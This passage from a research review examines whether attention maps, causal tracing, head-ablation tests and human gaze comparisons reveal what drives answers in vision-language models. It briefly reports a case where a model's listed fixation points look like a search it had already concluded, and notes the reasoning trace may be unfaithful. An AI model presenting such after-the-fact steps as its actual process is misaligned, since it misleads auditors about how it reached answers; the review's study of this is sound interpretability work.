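| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, temporal | 43% | 39% | −5.1 | −0.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, spatial | 68% | 55% | −10.6 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, causal | 81% | 66% | −12.6 | +0.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, temporal | 44% | 38% | −10.6 | −1.0 |

For spatial and causal details, the models lost 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the video normally adds, even though the response could still attend to every frame. Within the prompt, the two descriptions mattered much more than the instruction to choose between them.

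The temporal results are hard to interpret. Both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, although they scored 77% and 73% on the same pairs when they only had to reply "A" or "B". Testa and colleagues trace part of the problem to wording. When the correct caption contained "while", as 523 of the 1,600 did, Qwen2.5-VL preferred it only 13% of the time and LLaVA-OneVision 17%. Blocking attention may therefore change a model's preference for reasons unrelated to how it handles time.

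They also cut off particular types of word in the descriptions. Nouns were consistently among the most affected, perhaps because they name things visible in the video. Verbs mattered more for temporal details in Italian, but less so when the researchers repeated the test on a smaller set of English translations.

### Where the evidence about an object enters

The indirect route starts with the tokens that depict the relevant object. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced these tokens with an average taken from 10,000 unrelated images before passing the input to the language model. The questions were about short videos, such as which object a person threw, and the model had answered all of them correctly before the replacement.

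In a video-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT, replacing the object's tokens (354 on average) lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 100% to 17.3%. Also replacing a two-token margin around the object lowered it to 7.4%. Replacing 900 random tokens lowered it only to 89.3%.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues built a large drop into the test by keeping only questions that the model got wrong when they masked the object. We still learn that the surrounding tokens contain some of the object's information, and that the model can lose many other tokens without much harm.

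They also replaced the object's tokens with the embedding of its name, such as "towel", and accuracy recovered to 82.9%. They take this as a sign that the model reasons with concepts close to language. But the name is the answer to these questions, so the test may only show that the model can copy a word from its input.

A knockout experiment in the same paper seems to conflict with the studies of indirect routes. Blocking the answer position from attending to the object's tokens in every layer lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points, far more than blocking direct access did in the work of Shi and colleagues or Testa and colleagues. The type of question may explain the difference. When Kim and colleagues removed the options from their questions, the prompt no longer contained a correct option where information from the video could gather first, and the answer position collected information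 from the video itself as well as through the question.

Zhang and colleagues also cut the answer position off from everything except the object, which lowered accuracy by as much as 99 points. They conclude that the model needs the surrounding scene before it can use the object. However, their table lists the blocked tokens as "all tokens except the object". If those tokens include the question, the model's loss of access to it would explain the drop equally well.

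### What a blocked model can't tell us

Blocking connections, like replacing crops, puts a model in a state its training never covered, so the disruption alone may lower accuracy. Comparing the effect of blocking the same connections in different layers helps, because blocking that lowers accuracy only in certain layers is unlikely to be disruptive in general.

An unchanged answer is as ambiguous here as in the other tests, because another route may have taken over.

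Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. Gou and colleagues report the same two stages in a model with more than 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues say their object results also hold at 34 billion parameters, but their figures for yes-or-no questions don't support this. In the video-trained version, replacing 13 tokens that had unusually large values lowered accuracy to 1.8%, while replacing 304 object tokens lowered it to 11.7%, so almost any replacement seems to harm that model's accuracy.

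### Reading a heatmap drawn from the answer

Suppose someone asks a model which of two actions came first and draws a heatmap of attention from the answer position, and frame 2 is almost blank. In the models above, that would be weak evidence that frame 2 didn't matter, because its information could have passed into the words of the options many layers earlier.

The frame that a map highlights can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues let the question attend to only one of the four merged frames at a time. On multiple-choice questions, the correct answer's probability fell by more than 8 points with the first frame, but typically by less than 2 with the last. The last frame can contain information from all the earlier ones, so a map might highlight it even when the decisive event happened at the start. It didn't contain everything the model used, though, since restricting the question to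 the last frame in layers 10 to 20 lowered accuracy on NExT-QA from 75.1% to 71.9%.

The choice of layer matters too. When Shi and colleagues removed all the frames' tokens from layer 20 onwards, accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points on any test. A map of this model's attention to the frames in those layers would therefore show weights that hardly affect its accuracy. Applying a last-layer method such as STAA to a model like this would be risky, whereas rollout at least follows indirect routes.

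In models that request their own crops or frames, visual information may also reach the answer through the text the model writes. Kim and colleagues found that as a model described a video, it relied more on the verbs it had already written and relatively less on the video. If a crop-and-zoom model behaves the same way, it could read a street sign in its crop, write down the name, and then answer from that text with almost no attention on the crop. None of these five studies tested a model that requests its own crops or frames.

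To test whether an answer needs a particular frame, an auditor should block every later token, including those from later frames, from attending to that frame in every layer. The frame's information then can't reach the answer through the language model. If the vision encoder has already merged two frames, as in Qwen2.5-VL, the auditor has to block both. This has much the same effect as blacking out the frame, without showing the model a black picture.

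## Testing whether attention over images shows what drives the answer

The video experiments give good reason to distrust a heatmap drawn from the answer position. Attention over a single image has worked better for one practical purpose, deciding where to crop.

### Choosing crops from attention

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LookWise*, do this without training the model at all:

1. The model answers from the whole image. If the average probability of the answer's tokens is high enough, that answer stands.
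2. Otherwise, the model names the objects the question is about, such as "red sign", and receives a new prompt asking where they are.
3. A program takes the attention from the object's name to the image tokens in one layer, averaged over the heads. It slides windows of several sizes over this map and finds the position with the most attention for each size.
4. It crops the sharpest of these windows, and the model answers again from the crop and the whole image.

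The sharpness of a window is

$$\Delta = \frac{V_{\max} - \mathrm{mean}(V_{\text{adj}})}{w \times h}$$

where *V*<sub>max</sub> is the total attention inside the window, *V*<sub>adj</sub> the totals in the four windows next to it, and *w* × *h* its size in tokens. A 4 by 4 window with a total of 0.40 and neighbours averaging 0.08 scores 0.02. An 8 by 8 window with 0.60 and 0.12 scores only 0.0075, so the program prefers the smaller one.

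With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this cropping method raised accuracy on V\*Bench from 75.9% to 86.4% and on the 8K version of HR-Bench from 58.9% to 70.0%. Without the step that asks about the object by name, the V\*Bench score was 75.9%, the same as with no crop. Attention taken from the full question often covered only one of two objects, such as a ladder but not the wagon beside it, or fell on an adult when the question was about a child.

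Another problem with raw maps is that the layer most focused on the target varies between images. In *ConFoThinking*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) scored each layer by dividing the average attention on the target's tokens by the average over the whole image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this score peaked most often at layer 22, but only in 19.3% of examples, so any fixed choice of layer misses the peak for most images.

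One solution is to train the model to write a short phrase about what to inspect, and to concentrate that phrase's layer-22 attention inside an annotated box. After training, attention peaked in that layer for 63.7% of examples. A separate detector converts the attention map into a box for cropping the image. On V\*Bench, accuracy rose from 84.3% with no crop to 92.1% with this method, compared with 86.4% when the original model wrote its own box coordinates. Without the training that concentrates attention, the method scored 88.0%.

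These gains show that attention, read in the right way, often points to the right part of an image, but not that it explains the answer. The crop gives the model new input, and it is most useful when it corrects a wrong answer. In such cases, the first attention map can be centred on the right object even though the model failed to get the answer from that object.

### The right place and the wrong answer

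Wu and colleagues examined V\*Bench questions on which the model requested a box that almost completely missed the target and then answered wrongly. Attention was higher on the target than in the requested box in the middle layers, but lower in the late layers. They infer that attention drifts in the late layers and makes the coordinates wrong, but it could also have shifted because the model had already settled on the wrong box.

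Other studies have also found that a model's attention doesn't reliably indicate whether its answer is correct. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers often focus on the correct evidence when the answer is wrong, and that highlighting this evidence for the model improves its answers. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), attention sometimes covered the right object but the text gave it a wrong attribute. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives nearly the same amount of attention to objects in the picture as to objects it has hallucinated.

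How concentrated an attention map is doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct, either. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.001 between concentration and correctness over 3,090 examples. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. So the models need information in those patches, but the map's concentration doesn't show whether they have used it well.

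### Building a map from answers instead

*AnswerMap* (2026) introduces a method that avoids attention altogether. A program cuts the image into eight horizontal bands and eight vertical ones, shows the model each band alone, and asks whether the thing in the query is present. The score for the cell where row *i* crosses column *j* is

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\; p_j^{\text{col}}$$

where each *p* is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". If the row has a probability of 0.9 and the column 0.8, the cell scores 0.72. This takes 16 runs of the model and only the probabilities of the two words, so it also works on closed models that provide them. The researchers demonstrated it on GPT-6-sol.

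The usual alternative, occlusion, covers one cell at a time and measures how much the answer changes. Suppose a street's name appears on a sign at the top left and on a bus at the bottom right. Covering either one may not change the answer, so occlusion may mark neither. AnswerMap marks both because each is enough alone. It also marks the top right and bottom left, where the rows and columns of the two objects cross, although the name doesn't appear there.

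The researchers compared maps using an agreement test and a deletion test. In the agreement test, they asked the model to point at the object and measured how often the map ranked the cell it chose above a random one, where chance is 0.5. In the deletion test, they greyed out the eighth of the cells that the map ranked highest and counted how many correct answers changed. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. Gradient-weighted relevance is the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

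| Map | Agreement | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, deleting the region the model attended to hurt performance about twice as much as deleting a random region. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, deleting the attended region hurt performance no more than deleting a random one.

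AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is narrower than the table suggests. On three other models, the two methods changed nearly the same share of TextVQA answers, for example 51.1% and 50.3% with Qwen3-VL-8B. AnswerMap's clearer advantage is that it needs a quarter as many runs as occlusion.

Neither test shows that AnswerMap describes how the model reached its original answer. The map comes from 16 new questions about isolated strips, so it shows what the model can recognise in each strip. An accurate outline of the relevant text would pass the deletion test even if a different model had drawn it. An auditor can still use the deletion test to establish that an answer depends on the deleted region.

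### Attention sinks

*AnswerMap* attributes the poor result for attention to sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention but contain little that matters to the question. Sinks probably exist because a head's weights must add up to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, it can put its weight on one with a small value vector, which barely changes the head's output.

An attention sink, a patch that gets heavy attention whatever the question, can hide the useful signal in a heatmap. Suppose a patch of sky gets 0.5 of the attention for every question, while a cup gets 0.1 when the question is about the cup and 0.02 otherwise. The rise from 0.02 to 0.1 is informative, but the sky is always the brightest spot. In the *AnswerMap* experiments, the centre of the attention map hardly moved when the model pointed somewhere else.

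This helps explain why attention can be so useful in *LookWise* but worse than chance here. Shen and colleagues take attention from the object's name and look for a window that stands out from its neighbours. Wu and colleagues train the attention to fall inside a box. The *AnswerMap* baselines do neither.

The choice of baseline may also understate how well attention performs. The "best" layer scored 0.38 on agreement, below the last layer's 0.46, so the researchers evidently chose it by some other measure. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attention scored 0.63. A broad claim that attention fails the agreement test would therefore be too strong.

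Attention from a component trained to locate evidence can do far better on a deletion test. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions selected by such a component lowered accuracy on V\*Bench from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This result can't be generalized from that trained component to an ordinary model's attention.

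Results can differ between images as well as models. *AnswerMap* reports that Song and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous*, found that how faithfully attention shows what drives the answer varies by input, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer.

### Restoring one token at a time

Causal tracing works in the opposite direction from deletion. It starts with a ruined image and measures how much of the result comes back when researchers restore one piece of the model's internal state. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied it to vision encoders:

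1. They give the model the clean image and record its score. For CLIP, this is the similarity between the image and a description.
2. They corrupt the image and record the lower score.
3. They run the corrupted image again, but replace the state of one token in one layer with its state from the clean run.

The causal contribution of that token is the share of the loss that it recovers:

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

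If the clean score is 0.30, the corrupted score 0.20 and the patched score 0.25, Γ is 0.5.

They then compared Γ with the overlap between the token's patch and the box around the described object. Across 100 examples with CLIP, the correlation was only 0.062. Several of the most influential tokens lay entirely outside the box. The next table gives the correlation for four larger models under two kinds of corruption, diffusion noise and blur.

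| Model | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 |

The correlation is weak whichever type of corruption is used, although its size varies with the type and, for LLaVA-NeXT, so does its sign.

The measure of overlap is a more serious problem. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a patch inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues cite a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as evidence that influential tokens lie outside the target, but that token could be entirely inside it. Unless every box is the same size, the score also depends on both the token's position and the object's size.

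Even a token that really is outside the box may have picked up information about the object in earlier layers. The study is therefore weak evidence that models rely on the background. It is better evidence that a token's position is a poor guide to what the token contains, which is a problem for any heatmap that draws a late layer's scores back onto the picture. (The causal tracing didn't measure attention.)

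### Removing the whole object

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. They studied InternVL3.5-8B and two versions of LLaVA-1.5 on two tasks, naming the objects in a photograph and giving the box around one of them.

A model might name an object because the scene suggests it. To exclude such cases, the researchers erased the object from each photograph and used an inpainting program to fill the gap with plausible background. They kept only pairs where every model recognised the object in the original but not in the edited copy, which left 2,248 objects.

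They then replaced tokens at the entrance to the language model with an average visual token. The table gives accuracy on each task.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B, box | LLaVA-1.5-7B, name | InternVL3.5-8B, box | InternVL3.5-8B, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| The object's | 5.9% | 19.4% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| A similar number, ranked highest by gradients | 15.8% | 44.0% | 16.2% | 71.0% |
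| A similar number, at random | 35.1% | 56.6% | 70.5% | 83.0% |

The object's tokens clearly matter most. The gradient ranking, which is an attribution map, finds many tokens that matter for the box but is much worse at finding those that matter for the name. Removing the roughly 1% of tokens with unusually large values changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. These tokens were tested because they may store general information about the image, so they could plausibly have held hidden evidence.

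Both teams tested LLaVA-1.5, so the conflict with causal tracing comes largely from their different interventions. Suppose an object covers 20 tokens and restoring any one of them recovers 3% of the score, while restoring one background token recovers 40%. Tracing would rank the background token first, even though removing all 20 object tokens could still make the answer wrong. The choice of photographs also favours the object, because the researchers excluded those where the background was enough to answer the question.

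The arrangement of an object's tokens sometimes hardly matters for locating it. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the tokens inside an object, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on boxes didn't change. When they copied the object's tokens into the area around it, the predicted box grew to match. They describe the object as a container whose contents can be in any order, but this description fits InternVL3.5-8B less well, because shuffling reduced its accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%.

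They also used the inpainted pairs to trace individual attention heads. For each of 50 images, they ran the model on the edited copy but replaced one head's output with its output from the original photograph. They measured recovery with a fraction like Γ, based on the probability of the correct response. Most heads recovered almost nothing. Of the ten most important heads for each task, only two in LLaVA and one in InternVL were shared across tasks.

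The attention heads for naming objects and those for locating them can fairly be called "largely distinct", but they aren't independent. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top 50 heads for each task had 20 in common, while two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share two or three. Removing the naming heads also made the bounding boxes less accurate, so the models probably identify an object before they locate it.

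A map averaged over all heads therefore mostly shows attention from heads that contribute little to either task. When *LookWise* prompts a model to locate an object, the resulting attention may come from heads that matter for locating it but hardly matter for answering the original question.

### Choosing the heads, and the control

Several teams have tried to find a model's "visual heads" by ranking heads by how much attention they give to the region a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how much the resulting list depends on the setup. They produced 12 lists of 100 heads from Qwen3-VL-8B, one for every combination of two question types, two image sets and three sources of attention: the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the words of the answer.

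Lists of visual heads made from two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. The median overlap was 84 heads when the images changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when the source of attention changed. Two teams can therefore report quite different visual heads in the same model.

They then tested each list with two interventions.

- Masking stops the heads from attending to the image. The score is how much more this lowers the right option's probability on a picture that shows the right answer than on an unrelated one.
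- Steering forces the heads to attend to one cell in a grid of four pictures. The score is the right option's probability when they attend to its own cell, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.

For comparison, they drew 250 random sets of heads from the same layers, which had an average masking score of about zero. The best list, based on the words of questions such as "Find the truck", scored 0.126. The 100 heads with the most attention to the image overall scored −0.002. Evidently, a head can attend strongly to the image even when the model's answer doesn't depend on the information that head collects.

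Steering gave a very different result. The same list scored 0.148, almost the same as the 0.147 average of its random sets. Across all the lists, individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. A team that compared its list with only the set at −0.34 would conclude that its heads control where the model looks, while a team that used only the set at 0.84 would conclude that its heads do worse than random ones.

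Earlier work on "gaze heads" compared them against only one random set of heads. Its main result, that answers followed the steered comic panel 83.1% of the time, may well be correct, but such a comparison can't show that those particular heads are special. Kadir and Sonntag's own tests on other benchmarks have the same problem. One list of heads scored 0.288 for steering and a single random set scored −0.117, a gap that could be due to which random set was drawn. A single control is much less of a problem for masking, where random sets consistently score near zero.

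The strength of the steering probably contributes to the wide range. At the setting taken from the earlier work, the chosen heads put practically all their attention on one cell and none on the text. Forcing 100 heads to do this could disrupt a model in many ways. A small trial suggests that with weaker steering, some lists of heads do differ from random ones.

Masking also shows which attention the answer depends on. For the best list of heads, blocking attention only from the question and options to the image gave a score of 0.140, at least as large as the 0.126 from blocking the heads everywhere. Blocking them only at the last token gave 0.000. This matches the indirect route in video models, so a heatmap drawn from the last token would miss the attention that matters for these heads.

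## Comparing model fixations with human gaze

Researchers record where people look in a picture and measure how closely the model's fixations match. Unlike masking and steering, which change a model to find out what its answer depends on, this comparison does not change the model.

People see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their view, so they take in a scene by resting their eyes briefly on one spot after another. Each rest is called a fixation, and the sequence of fixations is called a scanpath. The scanpath depends on what the person is trying to do. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, describes a classic demonstration by Yarbus in which viewers moved their eyes over the same painting differently depending on whether they had to estimate people's ages or remember their clothes.

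A model has no eyes, so researchers must choose what to count as its fixations. Some use the coordinates it writes or its attention weights. Others use the glimpses it requests, the only one of the three that limits what the model receives.

### Scores, a centre baseline and a human ceiling

To compute the simplest score, a program blurs people's fixations into a heatmap and correlates it with the model's map. Other scores compare whole scanpaths. Dynamic time warping, for example, aligns two scanpaths and adds up the distances between matched fixations, so lower is better. A third kind measures, in bits per fixation, how well the model's points predict where a person looked. A score of 1 bit means that the model's points make the spots people fixated twice as probable, on average, as a map that gives every spot the same probability, and 2 bits means four times as probable.

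These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because people tend to look near the middle of a picture. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) reports that a policy that always looks at the centre scores high on Gaze-CIFAR-10, a set of gaze recordings for small photographs of single objects. The paper proposes the Gaze Consistency Score (GCS) to correct for this. Suppose that on one metric people score 0.80 against each other, a policy that always looks at a corner scores 0.20, the centre policy scores 0.60, and the model scores 0.65. If the corner score is rescaled to 0 and the human score to 1, the model scores 0.75 and the centre policy 0.67, a lead of only 0.08 for the model. GCS combines several such leads and adds a term for how the gaze moves. A model with a GCS of zero does no better than the centre policy.

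People also disagree with each other, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, found an average correlation of only 0.248 between two people describing the same picture. A model that scores 0.222 therefore reaches about 89% of the human level. A model could exceed that level, because one person's map is noisy and a map averaged over many people could predict an individual's map better than another individual's map does.

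Agreement between model and human gaze also varies from image to image. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains vision transformers to share human attention biases, calculates agreement separately for each image. These scores can show whether a model improved on all images or only on those with one obvious thing to look at.

### Glimpse models that never learned from gaze

*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a model whose input resembles that of the eye. Like the glimpse network of 2014, it receives a picture piece by piece. Each glimpse is sharp at the fixation and gets steadily coarser with distance, and the model writes what it extracts into a two-dimensional memory laid out like the picture. A policy then produces a map of possible next locations and samples one. The policy learns by reinforcement learning while the rest of the model learns either to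 classify the picture or to label its regions.

The learned fixations tended to land on informative places. Their overall pattern differed between tasks and datasets but stayed consistent when Hassler and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points. The pattern therefore probably comes from the task, the pictures and the model's design rather than chance. The effects of the task and the pictures are harder to separate, because datasets for classification and region labelling contain different kinds of photographs.

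The model also learned to avoid places it had recently looked at, a tendency psychologists call inhibition of return in people. It wasn't rewarded for this, but a system that remembers its glimpses gains little from repeating one, so the model could behave like people without sharing their mechanism.

In another experiment, they trained some models on glimpses at random locations and then gave them the learned scanpaths at test time. These models still did worse than models that had learned the task and the policy together. A good path for one model may therefore be less useful to another, and the same could be true of a path borrowed from a person.

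Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *EVA*, argue that accuracy often comes at the expense of human-like looking, which they call an "alignment tax". Their model, also called EVA, classifies tiny photographs from a few glimpses and learns only from the correct labels. It has three main additions to older glimpse networks:

- A convolutional network, or CNN, extracts stronger features from the sharp part of each glimpse.
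- Variance control spreads the next fixation more widely when recent prediction errors depart from their longer-term average.
- A gate regulates how much a new glimpse changes the part of the model that classifies.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, the photographs behind Gaze-CIFAR-10. RAM is the 2014 network, and Saccader is another glimpse model.

| Model | Accuracy | GCS |
|---|---|---|
| RAM | 62.3% | −0.041 |
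| Saccader | 77.8% | −0.001 |
| EVA with only the CNN added | 70.0% | −0.023 |
| EVA without the gate | 79.0% | 0.026 |
| EVA without the CNN | 62.4% | 0.057 |
| EVA | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| EVA with a pretrained feature extractor | 76.1% | 0.080 |

The version with only the CNN is more accurate than RAM, but its path resembles human gaze less than a fixed gaze at the centre does, which supports Pan and colleagues' argument. They explain that a strong feature extractor reduces the need to gather evidence from several places.

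Accuracy and resemblance to human gaze are different goals, but it is doubtful that they generally conflict. The full EVA is the most accurate model in the table and has the second-highest GCS, while RAM does badly on both. Removing the CNN from EVA lowered GCS slightly but improved the four older metrics, including dynamic time warping, so whether the CNN makes the gaze path less human depends on the metric. The *Debiasing* paper, which introduced GCS, found only a modest relationship between accuracy and resemblance, and its most accurate model was not its most human-like.

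### Attention maps against the gaze of 49 people

Christian and colleagues recorded 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some viewers described the scene, and others described what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The researchers then trained four small captioning models on the same tasks, without any gaze data. Each model paired an image encoder, either a CNN or a vision transformer (ViT), with a text generator, either a transformer or an older recurrent network called an LSTM. They also tested two large pretrained models, Molmo and Qwen3.5.

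To remove the centre, they calculated a partial correlation. If *r<sub>mh</sub>* is the correlation between the model's map and a person's, and *r<sub>mc</sub>* and *r<sub>hc</sub>* are the correlations of those two maps with the average gaze on the other 199 pictures, then

$$r_{mh \cdot c} = \frac{r_{mh} - r_{mc}\, r_{hc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mc}^2)(1 - r_{hc}^2)}}$$

For the model with a CNN and an LSTM, the three averages are about 0.22, 0.55 and 0.23, which give roughly 0.12. The published figure, calculated picture by picture, is 0.11. The table shows how well each map agrees with people describing the scene, as a percentage of the agreement between two people.

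| Map | Raw | With the centre removed |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 54% |
| ViT and LSTM | 83% | 63% |
| CNN and transformer | 61% | 48% |
| ViT and transformer | 48% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% |
| Average gaze on the other pictures | 94% | −3% |
| Strength of edges in the picture | 80% | 66% |

Before the correction, people's average gaze on other pictures matched human gaze on a given picture better than any of the four trained models, even though it contains no information about that picture. After the correction removed the centre, Molmo kept nearly all of its agreement with human gaze, while Qwen3.5 lost half.

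The last row gives a reason to doubt that resemblance to human gaze is a sign of understanding. Once the centre was removed, a program that only measures edges agreed with human gaze more than any of the four captioning models did. The comparison somewhat favours the edge map, because Christian and colleagues blurred it by the amount that suited it best and left the models' maps unblurred. On the task about a person's attention, both LSTM models did better than the edge map.

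The LSTM models had better raw scores, but their maps would be nearly useless to an auditor. They spread attention over about 195 of the 196 patches, while people's gaze was as concentrated as an even spread over 18 to 26 patches. The LSTM models could still score well because the correlation depends only on how the patches are ranked. A map with weights between 0.0050 and 0.0052 gets the same score as a sharply peaked map that ranks the patches in the same order.

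Molmo's 89% also describes only one of its 784 attention heads, which the researchers chose because it matched human gaze best. The match held on pictures they hadn't used to choose the head, so it isn't due to chance. But Kadir and Sonntag's masking tests showed that a head can attend to the image without affecting the answer, and nobody masked this head to see whether Molmo's answers changed.

### Pointing with the same goal as a person

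Zhang instead asked two models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4, to write the coordinates of the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes. One prompt was to search for a named object, and the other was to study the scene for a memory test. Ten people had done each task with the same pictures. The table gives the correlation between Qwen's map and each group's.

| Qwen's task | People searching | People memorising |
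|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Memorise, object present | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Memorise, object absent | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Qwen and Gemma both matched people's gaze better when the model and the people had the same goal. This comparison is a useful control because a preference for the centre would raise the correlation whether or not the goals matched. When the object is present, a match may show only that the model can find it, but when it is absent, the model needs some knowledge of where such objects usually are. The two models' attention maps showed the same pattern but generally matched people less well, and the correlation for Qwen's maps fell to 0.21 in searches where the object was absent.

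The order of the points was much less humanlike. Zhang compared each model's sequence with random reorderings of the same points. The model's order matched human scanpaths hardly any better than the random orders in searches, and somewhat better in the memory task.

One of Qwen's reasoning traces suggests why. Asked to find a bottle in a picture of a buffet, the model wrote that there was no bottle. It then listed places where one might be, starting with the area behind a stack of plates. Zhang reports that it often worked in this order when the object was absent. An auditor who received only the points could mistake them for the steps of a search, although by the model's own account it had already reached its conclusion. (The trace may not be faithful either, as Zhang acknowledges.)

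### Training a model on human gaze

A model trained to imitate gaze will naturally resemble people more, so its main test is whether anything else improves. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. A large model used each picture, question and list of fixations to write a worked example that links every reasoning step to a point in the image. It could skip fixations or add points of its own. The Gaze-Guided Reasoner (GGR) is Qwen3-VL-8B trained first on these examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and format but used no gaze.

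The control, No-Gaze, went through the same procedure, except that the large model never received the fixations.

| Training | Accuracy over six benchmarks | Bits per fixation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 0.46 |
| Reinforcement learning with written points only | 66.7% | 0.60 |
| No-Gaze | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Examples that explain every fixation | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| GGR | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| One half of the people predicting the other | – | 1.97 |

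GGR's fixations resemble human gaze more closely than No-Gaze's do, but GGR is no more accurate. Alignment with human gaze was 0.69 bits higher in GGR than in the untrained model. Most of that gain also appeared without any gaze data, since No-Gaze was 0.53 bits higher than the untrained model.

Forcing the model to explain every fixation made it less accurate. Before reinforcement learning, this version scored 55.9%, about the same as a version trained on fixations from the wrong pictures (55.8%). Sarch and colleagues point out that human gaze also reflects limits of memory and perception that models don't share. A person may look back at a chart's legend because they have forgotten it. A model's path doesn't have to resemble a human's to be effective. The version trained only by reinforcement learning with written points is more accurate than the one that explains every fixation, although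 its points match human gaze far less well.

Gaze did make the points more accurate. A judge model rated 84.1% of GGR's points as on or near what the text described, compared with 79.8% for No-Gaze. More accurate points make the reasoning easier to check. But the model receives the whole image throughout, and the points are only citations in its text. The researchers didn't remove what lay at those points, so the result doesn't show that the answers depended on it.

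Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, applied gaze directly to a robot model's attention. Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so a separate network predicted where a person would look. During training, a penalty pulled the model's attention *S* towards the predicted gaze *G*:

$$\lambda \sum_j G_j \ln \frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

If human gaze is split equally between a plate and a bowl and the model gives each 0.25 of its attention, the sum is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is zero when the two distributions match.

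Pani and Yang measured the effect by adding up the share of predicted gaze that fell on the ten patches with the most attention. This share rose from 19% to 51%. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. On a real robot, success rose from 32% to 44% for placing a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% for putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% for doing this with several cups.

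The rise in overlap mainly confirms that the training worked, because the penalty pushes the model toward the same kind of predicted gaze that the score uses. In a separate eye-tracking check, the 32 patches people looked at most overlapped the predicted ones by 68.6%, so the predictions are reasonable but can't replace recordings of real gaze.

On the LIBERO tasks that depend on an object's position, the ordinary model succeeded 85.9% of the time and the gaze-trained one 95.5%. More than half of this improvement came from one of the ten object positions, where success doubled from 50% to 100%. Pulling attention towards an even spread lowered success to 57.1%, so changing this attention clearly affects what the robot does. With gaze predictions from DeepGaze, which works on single images, success was 86.3%, almost no better than without gaze. The model seems to benefit more from predictions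 that follow the course of an action than from human-like attention in general.

The strength of the penalty also mattered, and λ worked best at 0.001. At 0.01, the average over all the LIBERO tasks was 82.2%, no real improvement on the ordinary model, and at 10 it fell to 41.6%. Like Sarch and colleagues, Pani and Yang found that gaze helps more as a hint than as something the model must copy.

### When a path looks human

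A model's fixation path is easier to follow when it resembles a human's. If a model that has to read a street sign fixates the sign, we understand the choice at once, while a fixation on empty sky gives us a reason to investigate. But a match with human gaze is evidence only that the path is plausible, not that it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

Comparing mistakes can expose differences that a gaze map might miss. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) had people and multimodal models search for a yellow square among yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles. People found this easier than a related search because they could ignore everything blue, which left fewer objects to check. It was the hardest search of its type for the models. Their mistakes were enough to show, without fixation data, that they didn't use colour to narrow the search.

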